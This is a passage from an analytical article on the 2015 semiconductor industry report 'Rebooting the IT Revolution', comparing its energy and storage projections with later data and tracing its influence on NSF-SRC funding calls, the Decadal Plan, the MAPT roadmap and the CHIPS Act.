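| Data centres, 2025 (implied by McCarthy) | 2.8×10^18 J | 2.7% | 0.6% | 310 times |
| Data centres, 2030 forecast (IEA) | 3.4×10^18 J | about 3% | 0.8% | 250 times |
| All computing and communication, about 2020 (University of Glasgow) | 1.1×10^19 J | 11% | 2.5% | 80 times |

Data centres' energy use would have to grow by 51 percent every year from its 2025 level to match, by 2040, the amount of energy the world was expected to produce. If it kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17 percent, it would reach about 2 percent of that amount. Phones, computers and networks would add to this, but on any of these estimates the 2015 projection will be wrong by a wide margin.

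The share is much larger in the United States. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate the country's data-centre electricity use by counting the servers and chips that manufacturers ship, multiplying by the average power of each, and adding cooling and other overheads. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put it at 192 TWh (6.9×10^17 J) in 2024, which was 4.7 percent of American electricity. Their main forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh (2.3×10^18 J), with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. At 649 TWh, data centres would use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity and account for a third of the growth in demand from 2024. The figures exclude cryptocurrency mining.

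This forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's, because it puts the United States alone at about two thirds of the agency's world total. In 2025 the IEA expected only about 430 TWh for the country in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship. Their forecast may be somewhat high, because they lacked data on where companies install custom AI chips and assumed all of them go to the United States. With 15 percent fewer AI chips, the forecast is 578 TWh. The largest uncertainty is how hard AI servers work when they answer users' requests and how much power they draw while idle. Higher values for both raise the forecast to 782 TWh.

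### Which premises have held

Efficiency kept improving, but more slowly at the level of the transistor, as SIA and SRC had expected. Zhirnov's 2021 slides give 6×10^-18 J per transition for processors. That is a 4-fold to 17-fold improvement on the Core i7 in roughly a decade, depending on whether inactive transistors are included, compared with an average of about 70-fold per decade between 1994 and 2011.

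Efficiency gains per task have been far larger. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, thanks to better software as well as better chips. If AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now. A projection based on transitions leaves out most of this gain, because better software gets the same result with fewer transitions.

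The premise that demand would grow fast has proved more accurate, and AI is now the main reason. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, Kauf (2026) projects 40 percent growth for conventional data centres between 2025 and 2030. Together with the totals, these rates imply that AI-focused centres used about a third of data-centre electricity in 2025 and will use slightly more than half in 2030. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25 percent a year, close to the 26 percent that SRC projected for all general-purpose computing.

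People have used the savings from efficiency to run more demanding tasks. Generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to make up nearly 40 percent of all servers installed in American data centres by 2030. The IEA also found that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025.

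Scarcity has begun to limit growth, as Rowen predicted, but the world has enough energy for computing. Data centres accounted for only about 8 percent of the growth in world electricity use in 2025. Developers are instead short of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and the fast memory that AI chips need, and Kauf's timeline for these bottlenecks spans several years. The IEA says the bottlenecks make its faster-growth scenarios less likely over the next few years, but it sees room for faster growth after 2030, once manufacturers and grid operators have caught up. In the highest case in its 2025 report, data centres use around 4.4 percent of the world's electricity by 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*.

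## How the report fed into later research plans

In 2015 the Semiconductor Industry Association and SRC wrote that government, universities and industry should next agree on more detailed research priorities, which would show where existing programmes left gaps. Several documents of this kind followed. The best-documented link is to a report published seven weeks later, which led to a small grant programme. The Decadal Plan of 2020–2021 took up far more of the content but did not credit the 2015 report.

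### The energy-efficient computing report

SRC and NSF held a workshop on energy-efficient computing in Arlington, Virginia, on 14 and 15 April 2015, two weeks after the workshop behind "Rebooting the IT Revolution". They released the resulting report on 20 October. NSF stated in *New report on energy-efficient computing* (2015) that the October report "builds upon" the Rebooting report. Tom Theis of SRC, who had sat on the Rebooting steering committee, also spoke for the October report, and Sankar Basu of NSF, who had attended the March workshop, managed the grant for the April workshop.

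The October report covers only one of the eight research areas of "Rebooting the IT Revolution", but in much more technical detail. According to Semiconductor Digest's *New NSF-SRC report on energy efficient computing*, which reprints the findings, the participants wanted researchers to design new devices and their circuits together, because a switch that behaves differently from a transistor needs different circuits. They suggested a "steep slope" switch, which turns on and off over a smaller change in voltage and so could run at low voltage without leaking. They also suggested a circuit that recovers most of the energy each time it switches instead of losing it as heat, and devices that both compute and store data, so that less data has to move.

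NSF and SRC then offered funding for this research. Their joint call for proposals, *Energy-Efficient Computing*, closed on 28 March 2016 and offered up to $4 million a year for four to eight university projects. Large teams could receive $800,000 to $1.6 million a year for three years. Proposals for new computer architectures had to aim for at least a hundredfold cut in energy per operation, compared with the conventional supercomputers expected at the end of the industry's roadmap. For the call, NSF and SRC copied whole passages on new devices almost word for word from the October report. SRC would get a royalty-free licence to inventions from the jointly funded work. A second call with the same title closed in March 2017.

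Documents therefore connect "Rebooting the IT Revolution" to a federal funding call, but they don't prove that the call depended on the report. In the award record for the April workshop, *Workshop on Energy Efficient Computing* (2015), NSF already mentioned that its findings might form the basis of new programmes with SRC. The award dates from May 2015, three months before SIA and SRC published the report. When Basu (2016) introduced the first call in *New NSF Partnership with the Semiconductor Research Corporation on Energy-Efficient Computing*, he tied it to the NSCI and to a new White House grand challenge and did not mention "Rebooting the IT Revolution".

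### The White House grand challenge

The White House announced that challenge on the same day as the October report. In *A Nanotechnology-Inspired Grand Challenge for Future Computing* (2015), its science office wrote that it had considered more than 100 responses to a request for ideas. It chose the idea of a computer that could learn from data, use what it had learned to solve unfamiliar problems, and be as energy efficient as the human brain. SIA and SRC had singled out two other candidates, the rice-grain sensor and the chip 100 times faster.

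SIA nevertheless wrote, in *New White House Research Initiative Will Advance Semiconductor-Driven Technologies*, that the challenge was "intended to address recommendations" from "Rebooting the IT Revolution". The dates make this doubtful. *Sensible Machine Grand Challenge* (Williams and DeBenedictis, 2016) traces the idea to a proposal that Stanley Williams of Hewlett Packard Labs submitted on 24 June 2015. The science office shortlisted it on 30 July, a month before SIA and SRC released their report.

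The March workshop could still have had some influence. Two people from the science office and one from the office that coordinates the nanotechnology initiative attended it nearly three months before the request for ideas went out. Williams and DeBenedictis also list Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov of SRC among the project's reviewers and team members, but don't say when they joined. None of this shows that the workshop changed the outcome.

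Work on the challenge also used the exception to the Landauer limit for operations that lose no information. Erik DeBenedictis of Sandia National Laboratories considered a circuit element that works like a synapse and changes its stored state only once in a thousand operations. He calculated that it would have to give off an average of at least about 0.006 kT of heat per operation, compared with 0.82 kT for the logic gate in Landauer's example. A learning machine that seldom needs to update its stored state could therefore, in principle, go well below the Landauer line on the 2015 chart, though DeBenedictis did not have a complete working example.

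Federal agencies later set out shared near-, mid- and long-term goals for the grand challenge in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *A Federal Vision for Future Computing*. The document is close to the government's part of the detailed priorities that SIA and SRC had requested, but the agencies wrote it for the grand challenge rather than N-CITE.

### The 14 research areas of 2017

The industry's own list of priorities came in March 2017 with SIA and SRC's *Semiconductor Research Opportunities* (2017). A group of industry experts, including chief technology officers of leading chip companies, worked on it for nine months and chose 14 areas:

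- advanced devices, materials and packaging
- interconnects, the wiring within and between chips
- intelligent memory and storage
- power management
- sensors and communication
- distributed computing and networking
- cognitive computing
- computing and storage that borrow from biology
- new architectures and algorithms
- security and privacy
- design tools and testing
- next-generation manufacturing
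- environment, health and safety
- measurement techniques

Most of the 2015 areas appear again in this list, some under the same or nearly the same name. "Intelligent storage" became "intelligent memory and storage", and "next-generation manufacturing paradigm" kept its name. Cyber-physical systems and the test platform for the Internet of Things are no longer separate areas. The additions, such as power management and measurement, are mostly things that chip companies need to make and sell chips. This probably reflects who wrote the list. All 71 named contributors came from companies, SIA or SRC, whereas a third of the participants in the 2015 workshop came from government. Twelve of the 71 had attended that workshop or sat on its steering committee, including Zhirnov and Celia Merzbacher.

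In the press release *Semiconductor Industry Sets Out Research Needed to Advance Emerging Technologies* (2017), SIA called for robust public investment without naming a sum. John Neuffer of SIA also expressed concern about cuts to basic research that the Trump administration had just proposed for fiscal 2018. SRC's president, Ken Hansen, said SRC was building research programmes to match the new priorities, so they affected how SRC planned to spend its members' money.

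### The Decadal Plan

SIA and SRC began work on the Decadal Plan in 2019, basing it on five workshops that the Department of Energy supported. At the computing workshop, held at Sandia in October 2019, they recorded the message that computation is "free" while communication is expensive, as they had said about wires in 2015. They released an interim report on 15 October 2020 and the full plan in January 2021.

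The Decadal Plan sets goals without choosing the technology to reach them. In *Questions and Answers from SIA/SRC Webinar on the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), SIA and SRC contrasted it with the ITRS, which had set detailed targets for shrinking transistors over a rolling 15 years. They wrote that nobody could yet identify a similar path to the new goals.

The interim report on the research plan by the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) and Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) does not mention "Rebooting the IT Revolution". The two groups trace the plan back to SRC's research goals of 1984 and the industry roadmaps of the 1990s. The slides for the plan's launch list 40 years of policy milestones, and the only entry for 2015 is a permanent tax credit for research.

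The plan repeats the 2015 report's prediction of "enormous amounts of data, far surpassing today's data flows", and three of its five "seismic shifts" repeat projections from the report's appendix. Ten of the 45 members of the plan's executive committee had taken part in the 2015 workshop, including Cavin and Zhirnov, who helped write the book chapter behind the 2040 energy calculation.

| Seismic shift | Main goal | Federal money requested per year | Counterpart in 2015 |
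|---|---|---|---|
| Analog electronics | Cut sensor data by a factor of 100,000 | $600 million | Research on sensors; no projection in the appendix |
| Memory and storage | Storage more than 100 times denser | $750 million | Appendix: stored data and silicon supply |
| Communication | Move 100 to 1,000 zettabytes a year | $700 million | Appendix: network capacity |
| Security | Keep pace with new threats | $600 million | Research on security; no projection in the appendix |
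| Computing energy | More than a million times the energy efficiency | $750 million | Appendix: energy for computing |

#### Storage and silicon

The storage projection extends Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's storage media. In 2015, SIA and SRC drew two trend lines. The lower one extrapolates total storage, including analog media such as paper and videotape, which had been shrinking since about 2000. The upper one extrapolates digital storage alone, which was growing much faster. Their figure of 3×10^24 bits in 2040 comes from the lower line. The interim report gives a range of 10^24 to 10^28 bits.

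SIA and SRC calculated the mass of silicon needed per bit by multiplying the area of a flash memory cell, 30 nanometres on each side, by the thickness of a standard wafer, 0.775 millimetres, and the density of silicon. The result was 1.63×10^-12 grams. The corrected total is 4.9×10^9 kg, twice the figure they published and about 200 times the 2.4×10^7 kg of wafers they expected manufacturers to supply in 2040. The interim report also contains an arithmetic error. It multiplies 10^26 bits by 10^-12 grams per bit and gets 10^10 kg instead of 10^11 kg. Both errors understate the shortage.

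The bigger problem is that the method counts the wafer underneath the memory cells, which accounts for nearly all of this silicon. The 2015 appendix includes a second calculation for an ideal block of flash with cells packed in all three dimensions, which would hold 10^16 bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, 3×10^24 bits would need about 700 tonnes of silicon, or 3 percent of the projected supply. Nobody can build such a block, but the calculation shows how much of the shortage comes from assuming a single layer of cells. If the higher forecast of 10^26 bits is right, the concern is more serious, because even the ideal block would weigh about 23,000 tonnes, nearly the whole projected supply for 2040.

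The storage goal is also too modest for the higher forecast. A hundredfold gain in density would reduce the material needed from 10^11 kg to 10^9 kg, which is still about 40 times the projected supply.

#### Communication

SIA and SRC projected in 2015 that the world's networks would carry about 10^23 bits a year in 2040. At that rate, sending 3×10^24 bits would take 30 years, which fits the "at least 20" years that they printed and the interim report repeats. However, the interim report uses 10^26 bits for the silicon estimate, and sending that many would take 1,000 years, so the two projections are based on different amounts of data.

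The new goal of 100 to 1,000 zettabytes (10^21 bytes each) a year is 8 to 80 times the capacity projected in 2015. SIA and SRC wanted links that reach a peak of 10^12 bits per second and use less than 10^-10 joules per bit. They also asked for networks that use their existing bandwidth better.

#### Energy, sensors and security

The energy projection reappeared in the revised form described earlier, with the much more ambitious goal of making computing a million times more efficient. The target in the launch slides is to lower the energy per bit transition from 10^-16 to 10^-18 J, which is only a hundredfold gain. To reach the goal, engineers would also have to do the same work with one ten-thousandth as many transitions.

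The analog goal is modeled on the brain. SIA and SRC estimated that the human senses take in 8.75 million bits per second, of which only about 100 reach consciousness, a reduction of nearly 100,000 times. They wanted sensors to similarly pass on only useful information. They cited a forecast of 45 trillion sensors in 2032, about 5,000 per person, producing 10^27 bytes a year. The forecast is very aggressive, given that the 2015 report put the number of sensors at 50 billion.

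The security section repeats the 2015 concern about chip components from outside suppliers and adds concerns about AI. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system mistake the sign for a speed limit sign. SIA and SRC also pointed to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of common processors that became public in 2018.

#### The funding request

The 2015 report gave no price for N-CITE. In 2020 SIA and SRC asked for an additional $3.4 billion a year in federal money throughout the decade, which they said would triple federal funding for semiconductor research. This implies existing funding of about $1.7 billion a year. By comparison, SRC had put a little over $2.2 billion in total into research since it began in 1982.

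The energy share, $750 million a year, is nearly 190 times the most that NSF and SRC had offered for energy-efficient computing in 2016. The committee divided the money according to market trends and its own analysis of research needs. The interim report does not estimate the cost of individual projects, so a reader cannot tell whether $750 million a year is enough for a million-fold gain.

### The packaging roadmap and the CHIPS Act

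SRC's next document, the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap, was meant to supply the missing methods. It covers ways to combine different chips in one package, often by stacking them. At a workshop in September 2022, Zhirnov presented it as the "how" to the Decadal Plan's "what". According to I-Connect007's *The MAPT Roadmap* (2025), about 300 people from 112 organizations worked on it, with funding from the Department of Commerce, and it sets research priorities to support the plan's seismic shifts. The 2015 report had also called for new packaging and three-dimensional manufacturing, but many engineers were pursuing these by then, so the overlap is weak evidence that the roadmap drew on the report.

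The third step in Zhirnov's diagram is research funding from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. That step lists two federal programmes, the National Semiconductor Technology Center and the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program. According to IBM's *Accelerating Semiconductor Research, Accelerating America*, Congress had already called for both in the 2021 defence act. That act became law on 1 January 2021, and members of Congress had introduced the chip legislation behind it in June 2020, four months before the interim Decadal Plan. The diagram is therefore better evidence of how SRC hoped to fund its research than of why Congress acted.

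The CHIPS Act provided about $11 billion over five years for research and development at the Department of Commerce. The Decadal Plan's request would have totaled $17 billion over the same period. The two sums are not directly comparable, because much of the CHIPS money was for prototypes, packaging and manufacturing, while SIA and SRC had asked for funding for fundamental research.

### What became of N-CITE

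N-CITE appears never to have gone beyond a proposal. SIA did not mention it in the 2017 press release, and by 2020 SIA and SRC were asking for a "Semiconductor Technology Leadership Initiative" instead. It had much the same purpose and also relied on partnerships between government, industry and universities. If N-CITE had existed, SIA and SRC would have had good reason to cite it as a precedent or ask Congress to expand it.

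The government funded research that N-CITE would have covered, including the exascale and quantum programmes under the NSCI. But agencies had their own reasons for that work, and some of it was under way before September 2015. The strongest evidence that "Rebooting the IT Revolution" influenced federal spending is the 2016 NSF and SRC call, worth at most $4 million a year.
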